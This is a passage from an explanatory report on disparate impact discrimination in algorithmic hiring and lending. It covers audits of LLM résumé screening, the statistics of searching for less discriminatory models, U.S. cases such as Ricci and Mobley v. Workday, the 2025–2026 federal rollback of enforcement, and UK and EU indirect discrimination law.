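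An applicant's name can also change many individual decisions even when the average gap is small. Llama 3.1 8B gave the two applicants different answers in 3,643 pairs, about 15 percent of the total. Most of these differences favored the Black applicant, but many favored the other applicant, so they partly cancelled out and the average effect was 3 points.

Other audits have had different results. Gao and colleagues report that Veldanda and co-authors detected no race or sex bias in 2023, but used real résumés that also differed in education and experience. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems* (Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues, 2026) cites two 2024 audits in which names affected the results, one by Wilson and Caliskan and the other by An and co-authors. In Wilson and Caliskan's audit, automated screening reproduced many of the racial and gender disparities of older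 hiring software.

Yashwant and colleagues, most of whom work for the staffing company ManpowerGroup, ran their own test with 100 base candidates and five jobs. They added signals of traits such as sex, age and disability, but not race, to the résumés, and a program ranked the candidates by how closely their résumés matched the job. Changes in scores and shortlists stayed within the limits the researchers set, but two measures of the ranking gave borderline results, one of them even for the neutral résumés.

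These audits used different models, prompts, résumés and tasks, so their results don't necessarily conflict. A model that answers "yes" to nearly everyone may show almost no gap and still rank one group lower. *Towards Effective Discrimination Testing for Generative AI* (2024) warns that researchers often test fairness in simplified settings that miss the complexity of real use. An employer would learn more by testing its own model with its own prompt and jobs.

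Swapping names on résumés can't reveal the effect of a neutral rule, such as rejecting everyone who has spent a year out of work, because the rule treats both résumés in a pair the same way. The experiments on human employers have the same limitation.

### Splitting a gap into paths

Measuring such effects requires résumés that differ between groups as real ones do. In *PopResume*, Yu, Park and Moon (2026) created 60,884 résumés for five occupations. They drew education and home state from census data, work experience from a long-running household survey, and names from official records. They had models score how well each applicant suited a job, then used path-specific analysis to divide the gap in scores between groups by how it arose.

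They treated education and experience as qualifications, and names and home states as proxies. The table gives hypothetical average scores for men and women with different combinations of qualifications and proxies.

| Group | Qualifications typical of | Names and addresses typical of | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | Women | Women | 58 |
| Men | Women | Women | 60 |
| Men | Men | Women | 64 |
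| Men | Women | Men | 61 |
| Men | Men | Men | 67 |

The total gap is 9 points. The direct effect is 60 − 58, or 2 points, because only the group changes between the first two rows. Giving men their own qualifications adds 4 points if their proxies are still typical of women (64 − 60) and 6 if their proxies are typical of men (67 − 61). Yu and colleagues average the two, so 5 points pass through qualifications. In the same way, proxies add 1 or 3 points, for an average of 2. In symbols, if Y(g, b, r) is the average score for group g with qualifications typical of b and proxies typical of r, and m and w stand for men and women, then

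qualification effect = ½ { [Y(m, m, m) − Y(m, w, m)] + [Y(m, m, w) − Y(m, w, w)] }.

The proxy effect exchanges the roles of the second and third positions.

The researchers analyzed 120 combinations of model, occupation, résumé format and protected trait. Both qualifications and proxies had significant effects in 53 of them. Only proxies had significant effects in six, and only qualifications did in another six. In six more, direct and indirect effects canceled out, so the total gap looked negligible and an audit of selection rates alone would have missed these effects.

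The calculation assumes that the analyst has correctly labeled each variable as a qualification or a proxy. The same labels would have attributed the whole effect of Duke Power's diploma requirement in *Griggs* to qualifications. If 3 of the 5 qualification points in the example come from education that the job doesn't need, the employer can justify at most 2 points. Home state could be wrongly labeled a proxy if the employer has a good reason to hire locally. The labels also don't account for how heavily a model weights each variable, so a model that gives experience twice the weight it deserves still appears to be using a legitimate qualification.

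Yu and colleagues accept that other labels are possible and that whether a path is fair depends on legal and social judgments. The blog post *Beneath every application of causal inference to ML lies a ridiculously hard social science problem* (2023) criticizes these methods more broadly for assuming that the causal diagram is known. It also warns against treating race as only skin color.

The direct effects are a particular reason for caution, because the analysis found them in 49 of the 80 combinations where the résumé didn't state the applicant's race or sex. Yu and colleagues conclude that the models inferred the trait from clues such as names, but names are supposed to belong to the proxy path. A model that receives only a résumé can respond to the trait only through something in the résumé, so a direct effect suggests that the measured variables missed some of what the text revealed.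 Part of the reason may be that the researchers grouped variables with many categories to make the estimates more stable. Men with women's first names are also so rare that it is hard to estimate how they would score.

### Defining a less discriminatory alternative

A plaintiff at the last step of a disparate impact case doesn't have to divide the gap into paths. It is enough to identify another rule that serves the selector's purpose as well and produces a smaller gap. For a selection model h, let U(h) be its performance and let

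Δ(h) = P(h = 1 | G = 1) − P(h = 1 | G = 2)

be the gap in selection rates. If h₀ is the current model, a less discriminatory alternative is a model h′ with

U(h′) ≥ U(h₀) and |Δ(h′)| < |Δ(h₀)|.

*What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas, 2024) adds that the reduction must be significant, and that it must be reasonable to expect both conditions to hold for future applicants, not just past ones.

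Accuracy is a common choice for U, but it can be a poor measure of what a business needs. Suppose 800 of 1,000 loan applicants would repay, and two models each make 100 mistakes. The first refuses 50 applicants who would repay and approves 50 who would default, while the second refuses 20 and approves 80. If the lender earns $2,000 on a repaid loan and loses $10,000 on a default, the first model earns $1 million and the second $760,000. *Operationalizing the Search for Less Discriminatory Alternatives in Fair Lending* (Gillis, Meursault and Ustun, 2024) therefore requires an alternative to be at least as good as the original model on both kinds of error.

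The law is less exact about how well an alternative must perform. According to *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024), some courts have required it to be "equally effective" or "equally valid," while the EEOC has suggested "comparably effective." *Algorithmic UDAP* (2025) reports that some financial institutions accept a model that performs within one or two percentage points of the current one, or one that outperforms an earlier version of their own system. A lender that only compares each new model with the current one could lose a little accuracy at every update, so it makes sense to compare it with the best earlier model as well.

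### Why equally accurate models can have different gaps

A model's accuracy depends on how many mistakes it makes, but the gap in selection rates between groups also depends on which group the mistakes affect. Suppose each group has 1,000 applicants, 500 of them qualified.

| | Model A, group 1 | Model A, group 2 | Model B, group 1 | Model B, group 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants rejected | 40 | 80 | 60 | 60 |
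| Unqualified applicants selected | 60 | 20 | 40 | 40 |
| Total selected | 520 | 440 | 480 | 480 |

Both models are 90 percent accurate, and both reject 120 qualified applicants and select 80 unqualified ones. Model A has an impact ratio of 0.85 and Model B has a ratio of 1. Computer scientists call the existence of many equally good models *model multiplicity*. In *Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024), Black, Koepke and colleagues argue that companies in housing, employment and credit should have a duty to look for such alternatives because they are so common.

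Reducing the gap can require some loss of accuracy if the share of qualified people differs between groups. If 500 of 1,000 applicants are qualified in group 1 and 400 of 1,000 in group 2, a perfectly accurate model has a 10-point gap in selection rates. Closing it takes at least 100 mistakes among the 2,000 applicants, so no model that is more than 95 percent accurate can have equal selection rates. Laufer and colleagues prove a general version of this result and point out that the limit matters only for extremely accurate models. Below that limit, an equally accurate model with no gap exists in theory, but a developer may be unable to build it from the available information.

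### Searching for an alternative

In the simplest search, the developer trains the same kind of model many times with different random starting points or samples of training data. The developer then discards any model that performs too poorly, chooses the remaining model with the smallest gap on a second set of data, and measures its performance on a third.

Laufer and colleagues tried this on census data, with models that predict who earns more than $50,000 a year. They repeatedly chose the model with the smallest gap from a group of 100 and compared it with the group's average on new data. "Utility" rises with true positives and falls with false positives.

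| Type of model, with resampled training data | Change in gap | Change in utility | How often the chosen model had the smallest gap on new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | −4.5 points | −0.011 (not significant) | 73% |
| Logistic regression | −1.7 points | −0.019 | 64% |
| Random forest | −1.0 point | +0.012 | 37% |

On a smaller German credit dataset, where the gap was already tiny, the search produced no significant improvement. Laufer and colleagues also warn against punishing a company for rejecting a model that later turns out to have a smaller gap, because a company searching in good faith will often do so.

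Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, found more room to reduce gaps between groups. Across repeated training runs on credit, employment and mortgage data, the largest and smallest gaps often differed by about 20 percentage points, while the highest and lowest accuracy usually differed by less than 5 points. After about 60 models, training another reduced the smallest gap found so far by only hundredths of a percentage point on average. But each dataset had only 3,000 records, and a large lender with millions would probably find less variation between models.

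Hays and colleagues also worked out when a company can stop. If the developer has trained t models and accepts a probability δ of being wrong, the chance that the next model beats the best so far is at most

1 − [ (t − 1)/δ + 1 ]^(−1/(t − 1)).

Multiplying this chance by the current gap gives a limit on the expected improvement from one more model. The developer stops when the limit falls below the cost of training one model divided by the value of reducing the gap by one unit. After 60 models, with δ at 5 percent, the chance is at most 11 percent. If the smallest gap so far is 5 points, one more model should therefore reduce it by at most about 0.6 points on average. After 500 models, the limit is about 0.1 points. The formula is cautious because it must hold even if the developer looks at every result before deciding whether to continue.

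The guarantee covers only repeated use of the same training method. When Obermeyer and colleagues trained a health program to predict illness instead of costs, the share of Black patients among those it selected nearly doubled. Repeatedly retraining the program on costs could not have revealed this possibility. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) recommends also searching across different types of model, and uses mortgage lending as its example.

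Gillis and colleagues use an exact search instead. For linear models, which add up weighted features, their program either finds the model with the smallest gap that meets the performance requirements or proves that no linear model does better. This gives a lender stronger evidence than a failed random search, but only for linear models and the data at hand. For models in general, Laufer and colleagues prove that finding the smallest possible gap is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every large problem. But they also show that a company with full information about the population can efficiently get very close to the smallest gap, so the difficulty is a weak excuse for missing a large improvement.

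Plaintiffs have a harder task because they may have little data and limited access to the model they are challenging, a problem that *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (2025) examines. For *The Fair Lending Model* (2026), Emily Black and co-authors conducted 35 interviews about lenders' own fair lending programs. They found that lenders have basic safeguards largely absent in other fields, but differ widely in how they test for discrimination and search for less discriminatory alternatives.

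### Improvements that disappear on new data

Choosing the model with the smallest of many measured gaps favors models whose gaps were underestimated by chance. Suppose 100 models all have a true gap of 5 points, and each measurement has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 1 point. The smallest measured gap will be about 2.5 points on average, so the search will seem to have halved the disparity even though the chosen model's true gap is still 5 points.

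*D-Hacking* (Black, Gillis and Hall, 2024) named this problem after p-hacking, in which researchers try different analyses until one gives a significant result. Black, Gillis and Hall trained four types of model on Boston mortgage data, using software meant to reduce the gap between men's and women's approval rates. They repeated this with ten random splits of the data into training and test sets.

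| Type of model | Average gap over ten divisions | Gap in the division most favorable to logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 10.6 points | 12.8 points |
| Logistic regression | 20.1 | 6.7 |
| Random forest | 9.5 | 10.9 |
| Support vector machine | 9.0 | 8.4 |

A company that reported only the last column could present the worst model as the best. Accuracy would not reveal the problem, since every model was between 91 and 94 percent accurate in both columns.

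A second danger is that future applicants may differ from past ones. When the researchers trained logistic regression on data from one part of Boston and applied it to another, the gap rose from 8.7 to 30.6 points. Testing on a random sample of the original data would not have revealed this increase, so a lender should also test its model on later applicants and other locations.

Plaintiffs can make the same mistake. With no limit on complexity, someone could write a rule that approves only those who repaid in the old data and everyone in the new data. It would be perfectly accurate on the old data and show no gap in approval rates between groups on the new data, but it would be useless to a lender. Laufer and colleagues point out that a court has no untouched data on which to compare a proposed alternative with the original. They suggest that courts ask whether the alternative could reasonably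 be expected to work on new applicants, and be more skeptical of a complicated model than a simple one.

They also distinguish between holding a company liable for choosing a model and letting it continue to use that model. If two models looked identical before use and only later data showed a difference, the company could not have known which was better. That is a good reason not to hold it liable for its original choice, but it doesn't justify continuing to use the worse model.

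### Training a model to meet the impact ratio

Some developers build the four-fifths rule into training by searching for the most accurate model whose impact ratio is at least 0.8. Raghavan and Kim object that this turns a rough screening test into the definition of fairness. A developer may never find out why selection rates differed between groups, or notice that the model now relies heavily on something undesirable, such as where applicants went to school.

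The impact ratio also doesn't measure whether the people selected are qualified. Suppose two groups each have 1,000 applicants, of whom 300 are qualified. An employer selects 200 qualified people from group 1 and 200 people at random from group 2, about 60 of whom are qualified. The impact ratio is 1, but the employer has passed over most of the qualified applicants in group 2 and hired about 140 unqualified people, who may fail in the job. Caro, Gillis and Nelson (2024) describe a similar problem in lending, where reducing unequal outcomes can mean making less accurate decisions about the most vulnerable borrowers.

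A model that meets the target on test data may still miss it with real applicants. Raghavan and Kim note that a company could add well-qualified members of the disadvantaged group to the test data, or use so few records that no gap is statistically significant. Even an honest developer has to guess who will apply, and a model that meets the target in New York may not do so in Atlanta.

They suggest that audits before use continue to compare selection rates, but also report three other measures:

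1. Predictive validity, or how accurately the model predicts the outcome overall.
2. Differential validity, or how much that accuracy varies between groups. In the example above, this would expose the random selection from group 2.
3. Subgroup calibration, or whether people with the same score have the same outcomes on average, whatever their group. This is essentially Cleary's definition of a fair test.

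A developer can calculate these three measures because the training data include outcomes, but the measures are reliable only if those outcomes are accurate. If supervisors underrated one group, a model could do well on all three by repeating their mistake. Comparing selection rates doesn't have this weakness, so it is worth using both kinds of test. Raghavan and Kim also want developers to document their choices, and they oppose giving companies legal immunity for passing an audit, because that would encourage companies to manipulate the audit.

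If a model has to produce a smaller gap between groups without using group membership, it may rely on proxies, giving extra weight to features common in group 2, such as not subscribing to the magazine in the earlier example. This helps members of group 1 who share those features but not members of group 2 who lack them. A developer can avoid this by choosing among models trained only to predict performance, but making that choice still involves looking at the group data.

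### *Ricci v. DeStefano*

Whether it is legal to choose a model for its effect on different groups depends partly on *Ricci v. DeStefano*, a 2009 U.S. Supreme Court case. In 2003, the city of New Haven, Connecticut, gave exams to firefighters seeking promotion to lieutenant or captain. Under the city's rules, only the top scorers could fill the vacancies, and none of them were Black. The city discarded the results, saying it feared a disparate impact lawsuit. Seventeen white firefighters and one Hispanic firefighter then sued for disparate treatment.

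The Court ruled 5–4 for the firefighters. Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote that the city had rejected the results because of the race of the people who did well, and that fear of a lawsuit did not excuse this. To justify such a decision, an employer needs a "strong basis in evidence" that it would lose a disparate impact case. The unequal pass rates were enough to begin such a case, but the Court found no strong evidence that the exams were unrelated to the jobs or that the city had refused an equally valid alternative.

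One proposed alternative was to weight the written exam at 30 percent and the oral exam at 70 percent, instead of 60 and 40, which would have made some Black candidates eligible for promotion. The Court saw no evidence that the new weights would be equally valid, and said that changing them after the exam could well have violated Title VII's ban on altering scores because of race. But it said that employers may consider, before giving a test, how to design it to give people of every race a fair opportunity.

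This distinction suggests that a company faces less legal risk if it compares models on old records before using them, and then applies one model to everyone, because no applicant has yet earned a result that the company would take away. Replacing a model for future applicants also seems safer than rescoring people who have already applied. Using race as an input to individual decisions is much riskier, since the model would then treat people differently because of their race.

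But *Ricci* does not settle the matter. If two models perform equally well and differ only in their random starting points, the size of the gap may be the company's only reason for choosing between them. An applicant whom the other model would have selected could argue that race determined the choice. The company could reply that nobody has a right to a particular random starting point, and that the law calls for adopting an equally good alternative with a smaller gap. This reply seems stronger if the company chooses the model before anyone applies, though a court could still see the choice itself as disparate treatment.

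## Whether unequal results without intent should be unlawful

Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991, but the Justice Department now considers the way agencies have enforced it unconstitutional. The dispute is partly about facts, such as why gaps arise and how employers respond to the threat of a lawsuit, and partly about whether employers should be liable for harm they did not intend.

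### The case for liability

A neutral rule can preserve the effects of exclusion long after the exclusion ends. Suppose Black people make up 20 percent of the qualified workers in a town. A company that has never hired Black workers drops that policy but fills its jobs through employee referrals. Black candidates make up 5 percent of white employees' referrals and 80 percent of Black employees' referrals. If a tenth of the jobs change hands each year and new hires mirror the referrals, the workforce will be about 4.5 percent Black after ten years. If the company had hired evenly from all the qualified workers, the figure would be about 13 percent. A ban on intentional discrimination does not cover the referral rule if the company uses it only to save money.

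Intent is also hard to prove. The trial judge in *Griggs* found no discriminatory intent, although Duke Power had introduced its tests on the day Title VII took effect. Even the Office of Legal Counsel, which wants to narrow the doctrine, accepts that the case involved at least a serious risk of intentional discrimination. When a program learns from supervisors' biased ratings, there may be no one at the company whose motives a court could usefully examine.

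Critics answer that courts can infer intent from circumstantial evidence, including statistics. That works in a case like *Teamsters*, where the disparity was huge and a manager made a revealing remark. It doesn't work against an employer that was merely careless, because there is no intent to infer. Supporters of liability compare this employer to a careless driver, who has to pay for an accident even though it was unintended. A critic can reply that nobody has a right to a particular job, so an employer wrongs no one by applying a foolish rule to everyone.

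Supporters also argue that the employer is in the best position to justify its rule. It knows why it adopted the rule and has the performance records, while a rejected applicant usually has neither. But justification can be expensive. The Office of Legal Counsel counts 34 "essential" documentation requirements for a criterion study under the Uniform Guidelines and 19 for a content study. An employer also needs ratings for about 85 employees to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.30 between test scores and performance.

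Small employers can sometimes rely on a vendor's validation study or one from a similar workplace, and they seldom have enough applicants for a gap in selection rates to be statistically significant. The cost of validation is therefore a better reason to simplify the validation rules than to end liability.

### The case against liability

Gaps can arise without employer bias, because groups may differ in who applies or in their earlier training. The Office of Legal Counsel argues that nearly every job qualification has a disparate impact on some group, which would leave most employers open to suit. The standard reply is that a gap is only the first step in a case, and an employer can still win if its practice is job-related.

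Executive Order 14281, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy* (2025), overstates the doctrine by describing it as a "near insurmountable presumption" of discrimination wherever outcomes differ "in certain circumstances." The plaintiffs in *Wards Cove* pointed to a stark racial disparity, and the Supreme Court still held that it did not make their case. In *Trump's Executive Order*, the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights accuses the president of fundamentally misunderstanding the law.

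A more serious objection is that employers may use quotas to avoid lawsuits. A company whose test has an adverse impact can validate the test, replace it, or quietly favor applicants of some races until its selection rates look acceptable. Title VII forbids such quotas, but they may be cheaper than a validity study and hard for outsiders to detect.

*Connecticut v. Teal* weakens this incentive to use quotas, because balanced final numbers do not protect an employer whose exam had an adverse impact at an earlier stage. Part of the incentive remains, though, because under the Uniform Guidelines, which predate *Teal*, agencies generally do not pursue an employer whose overall process has no adverse impact. Neither the executive order nor the Office of Legal Counsel gives figures on how often employers resort to quotas, so the size of the incentive is unclear.

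### *Inclusive Communities* and causation

The Supreme Court tried to limit the pressure toward quotas in *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project* (2015). A Dallas nonprofit claimed that Texas was concentrating subsidized housing in Black neighborhoods. The state had approved tax credits for 49.7 percent of the units proposed in areas where less than 10 percent of residents were white, and 37.4 percent of those proposed in areas that were at least 90 percent white.

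The Court held, by five votes to four, that the Fair Housing Act allows disparate impact claims. Justice Kennedy wrote that such claims can expose "unconscious prejudices and disguised animus." But he also required plaintiffs to show "robust causality" between a particular policy and the disparity, so that defendants aren't held liable for "racial disparities they did not create." The trial judge later ruled for Texas because the nonprofit had not identified a specific policy that produced the disparity.

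Requiring proof that an employer's rule caused the gap is a good answer to the complaint that the law punishes employers for statistics alone, but "cause" is ambiguous. Duke Power's diploma rule excluded a larger share of Black workers than white workers because segregated schools had given fewer Black students diplomas. The rule caused the gap if the test is whether the gap would shrink without it. But if an employer can avoid liability by pointing to something else that contributed, Duke Power could have blamed the schools.

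The Office of Legal Counsel says that the practice itself, "not external factors or other employer practices," must have caused the disparity. Read strictly, that requirement could defeat the claim in *Griggs*, where the Court ruled for the workers even though it knew that segregated schools had given them an inferior education. It makes more sense to ask what would have happened without the practice. This still protects an employer whose applicants differ for reasons unrelated to the practice, and it leaves open whether the practice is justified.

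### Scalia's objection

Justice Antonin Scalia agreed with the decision in *Ricci*, the New Haven firefighters' case, but wrote a separate opinion. The Constitution's equal protection guarantee prevents the federal government from discriminating by race, and Scalia argued that it must also prevent the government from requiring employers to do so. He wrote that disparate impact law puts "a racial thumb on the scales," because it often requires employers to examine the racial results of their policies and make decisions based on them. He predicted that the Court would eventually have to resolve the conflict between disparate impact law and equal protection.

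Defenders of the doctrine distinguish noticing a rule's effect on a group from treating a person differently because of race. An employer that replaces an irrelevant diploma requirement with a work sample applies the new standard to everyone. The *Ricci* majority left room for such changes before an employer gives a test.

The Office of Legal Counsel rejects this distinction. It considers even a neutral action intentional discrimination if its purpose is to change the racial balance. It also keeps the last step of a disparate impact case, in which an employer can be liable for refusing an equally effective alternative with a smaller gap. But an employer that adopts the alternative to reduce the gap seems to commit intentional discrimination as the Office defines it. The Office does not explain how an employer can avoid both risks.

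Scalia considered whether the doctrine could be saved by treating it as a tool to "smoke out" intentional discrimination. He doubted that existing law fit this description, because it gives employers no good-faith defense. The Office of Legal Counsel nevertheless adopts the idea and reads Title VII narrowly enough to fit it. Under its reading, aptitude tests, SAT scores and even high school graduation requirements are presumptively job-related.

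That presumption is hard to reconcile with the law. The Supreme Court struck down a high school diploma requirement in *Griggs*, and the 1991 Act makes the employer "demonstrate" that its practice is job-related. The Office has more support from *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), in which the Court limited a section of the Voting Rights Act to cases with a strong inference of intentional discrimination. The Court might narrow Title VII in the same way, but it would have to explain how that reading fits the burdens of proof Congress wrote into the statute.

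The constitutional objection is also strongest for race, because courts review classifications by sex less strictly and classifications by age hardly at all. For this reason, the Office's opinion does not cover age discrimination law.

### The federal retreat

President Trump signed Executive Order 14281 on April 23, 2025. It set a policy of eliminating disparate impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible" and directed agencies to give its enforcement low priority. It ordered a review of pending cases and existing court settlements, including those under fair lending and housing laws. It also called for guidance to help employers open jobs to people without a college education, a goal that disparate impact suits can also serve by challenging unnecessary degree requirements.

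Some of the changes concern Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which forbids race discrimination by organizations that receive federal money. The Department of Justice (2025) removed disparate impact from its Title VI regulations in December 2025. The Department of Education (2026) did the same on July 24, 2026, with immediate effect. It argued that the old rules had pressured schools to consider race when disciplining students. Mitropoulos and Hildonen (2026) say the department's civil rights office will now pursue only intentional discrimination, and they expect a legal challenge.

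The EEOC has stopped investigating complaints based on disparate impact, according to Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact*. Kalpana Kotagal, the only Democrat on the commission, objected that employers increasingly use AI tools that can be biased. In June 2026 the commission rescinded its 1979 guidelines on voluntary affirmative action. Employers can no longer defend themselves by showing that they relied on those guidelines in good faith, according to Venable's *EEOC Rescinds Affirmative Action Guidelines* (2026). Law360's *EEOC Eliminates Long-Standing Criminal History Guidance* reports that in October the commission revoked its guidance on arrest and conviction records.

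On July 21, 2026, the commission voted 2–1 to propose ending the workforce reports it has collected since 1966. Companies with at least 100 employees, and federal contractors with at least 50, must report the sex, race and ethnicity of their workers in ten job categories. The commission's stated reasons include the burden on employers and its view that it can enforce the law without the data (Greene, 2026, *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers*). Andrea Lucas, who chairs the commission, argued that the reports may encourage employers to discriminate (Olson and Savage, 2026, *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection*). The public comment period closed on August 24.

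The reports count employees, not applicants, so no one could use them to calculate selection rates or an impact ratio for a hiring test. But the EEOC has used them to set priorities and inform some investigations. The proposal would also end the related recordkeeping rules, according to Epstein Becker Green's summary. If an employer stops recording race or sex, both the employer and anyone who sues it will find it harder to detect a gap in its hiring.

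The EEOC also plans to repeal its interpretation of the Uniform Guidelines, which are the source of the four-fifths rule as agencies now apply it. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the agency sent the repeal to the White House for review in October 2026. The government's regulatory agenda projected a final rule in November and an effective date in January 2027, according to the National Law Review, but the repeal does not appear to have been final by early December. The repeal would not change how other agencies interpret the Guidelines.

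OPM, the federal personnel office, has already removed the Guidelines from its own hiring regulations, but it still requires agencies to use job-related selection methods based on a sound analysis of the job. The rules therefore preserve much of the reasoning behind validation, but the requirement does not depend on a gap between groups.

### What private plaintiffs can still do

Title VII is still in effect. The Justice Department's opinion does not have the force of law, and employers can still be liable for disparate impact, as Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) points out. A worker must first file a charge with the EEOC but can sue even if the agency drops the charge. Courts can also keep using the four-fifths rule as a rough guide after the Guidelines are gone.

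In *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), the Supreme Court held that private individuals cannot sue to enforce Title VI's disparate impact regulations. This left federal agencies as the main enforcers, and repealing the regulations removes most of the protection against neutral practices with unequal results in federally funded programs.

Even under Title VII, private suits cannot fully replace the EEOC. The agency could investigate an employer's records before anyone went to court, while a private plaintiff has to find a lawyer and plead a plausible case first. A plaintiff who wins can get back pay or a change in the practice but not damages, so lawyers have little reason to take such cases unless many workers can sue together.

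### *Mobley v. Workday*

In the most prominent current case, Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, sued the software company Workday in 2023 after employers using its hiring platform rejected him for more than 100 jobs. The plaintiffs allege that Workday's screening tools discriminate by race, age and disability, and their proposed class claims now include sex discrimination. In 2024 Judge Rita Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination but allowed the disparate impact claims to continue. She reasoned that a vendor could be liable as an employer's agent if the employer had delegated part of its hiring to the vendor's software.

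In May 2025 Lin preliminarily certified an age discrimination collective, so applicants could be notified of the suit and choose to join it. More than 15,000 have joined. In June 2026 she refused to dismiss claims under California law (Law360, *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit*). By September the plaintiffs were also seeking to represent whole classes of applicants (BIN 1230, *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action*, 2026).

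On November 10, 2026, Workday opposed the proposed classes and asked Lin to break up the age collective. Both motions are set for a hearing on March 9, 2027. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that Workday says the case involves three features, built by two developers and trained on different data, that each employer can configure or switch off. Workday also says there is no evidence that its AI scored most of the people who joined the collective.

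The dispute is partly about the level at which to compare results. The pymetrics study found that pooled results can hide large gaps at particular positions. If Workday's features work differently at each employer, a single ratio for the whole country could be just as misleading. A group suit may still be appropriate if one feature ranks older applicants lower everywhere, but the plaintiffs would need position-level data to show that.

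According to Workday, the data the plaintiffs obtained contain no ages, so their expert did not analyze age and gave no opinion on causation. If this is true, nobody has yet compared selection rates for older and younger applicants, which is a serious weakness in the age claim.

Workday's other statistical argument is much weaker. Workday says that plaintiffs describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on a challenged feature and from nearly 500 that had not. But people joined the suit because employers had rejected them, so their accounts can't show whether the features changed the rate of rejection. A better test would compare older and younger applicants' progress at the same employer before and after it switched a feature on.

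The Office of Legal Counsel left age out of its opinion, so its constitutional argument does not apply to the age discrimination collective action. Plaintiffs who sue over age face a different obstacle, because the law lets an employer rely on any reasonable factor other than age, which is easier to show than business necessity.

### State and city laws

Title VII generally leaves state laws against disparate impact in force, but Executive Order 14281 directs the attorney general to look for grounds to challenge those laws. Since January 2026, Illinois has barred employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect and from using ZIP codes as a proxy for a protected group. California's rules on automated hiring, in force since October 2025, treat an employer's testing for bias as relevant evidence in a discrimination case.

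*AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) reports that Connecticut's SB 5, in force since October 1, 2026, stops employers from using AI as a defense to discrimination claims. The law probably does more to discourage employers from blaming AI than to change the outcome of disparate impact cases, because employers were already responsible for tests they bought from vendors, and lack of intent was already no defense.

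New York City's Local Law 144 allows penalties of up to $1,500 per violation per day, but the city has enforced it weakly. The state comptroller reported in December 2025 that the city had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of noncompliance, while state auditors found at least 17 potential violations at the same companies. Even with strict enforcement, a company could comply while reporting an impact ratio of 0.5, because the law requires employers to publish an audit's impact ratios but sets no minimum.

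### Indirect discrimination in Britain and the EU

In British and EU law, "indirect discrimination" means applying a neutral rule that puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage without adequate justification. Britain borrowed the idea from *Griggs* in the 1970s. Under the Equality Act 2010, the employer must show that its rule is "a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim." EU directives require the means to be "appropriate and necessary." Both standards require the rule's benefit to justify its harm, so a slightly useful test with a severe effect may fail. The Justice Department's reading of Title VII would allow such a test.

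In *Essop v Home Office* (2017), the UK Supreme Court decided whether claimants must explain why their group does worse. The Home Office, the interior ministry, required some civil servants to pass a skills test before promotion. Minority candidates passed at 40.3 percent of the white rate, and candidates aged 35 or older passed at 37.4 percent of the rate for younger ones. The probability of such results arising by chance was only 0.1 percent, but nobody knew the cause. The Court of Appeal had required the claimants to establish it.

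The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. Lady Hale wrote that the law requires a causal link between the rule and the disadvantage, but not an explanation of the link. The reason for a gap may be outside the employer's control and involve no wrongdoing by anyone. Statistics can establish the disadvantage, and the employer can then justify the rule. This seems right, because requiring an explanation would make poorly understood tests especially hard to challenge.

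Lady Hale also recognized that a gap between groups does not prove every individual's claim. A candidate who failed because he didn't turn up or didn't finish was not harmed by whatever made the test harder for his group, and the employer could try to prove that this was why he failed. The case went back to a tribunal, which still had to consider the individual claims and whether the test was justified.

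A companion case, *Naeem v Secretary of State for Justice*, shows how an employer can win without disputing the pay gap. The prison service paid chaplains partly by length of service, and Muslim chaplains had served for less time because it had not hired any as permanent employees before 2002. The Court found that the pay scale put them at a disadvantage, even though the earlier hiring policy was due to the small number of Muslim prisoners. But it upheld a tribunal's finding that the scale was justified while the service moved to a shorter one.

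The EU also regulates hiring software before anyone brings a claim. Its AI Act classifies programs that screen or rank job applicants as high-risk and requires developers to check their data for biases likely to lead to discrimination. These duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027. In the meantime, the existing ban on indirect discrimination applies to employers that use such software.
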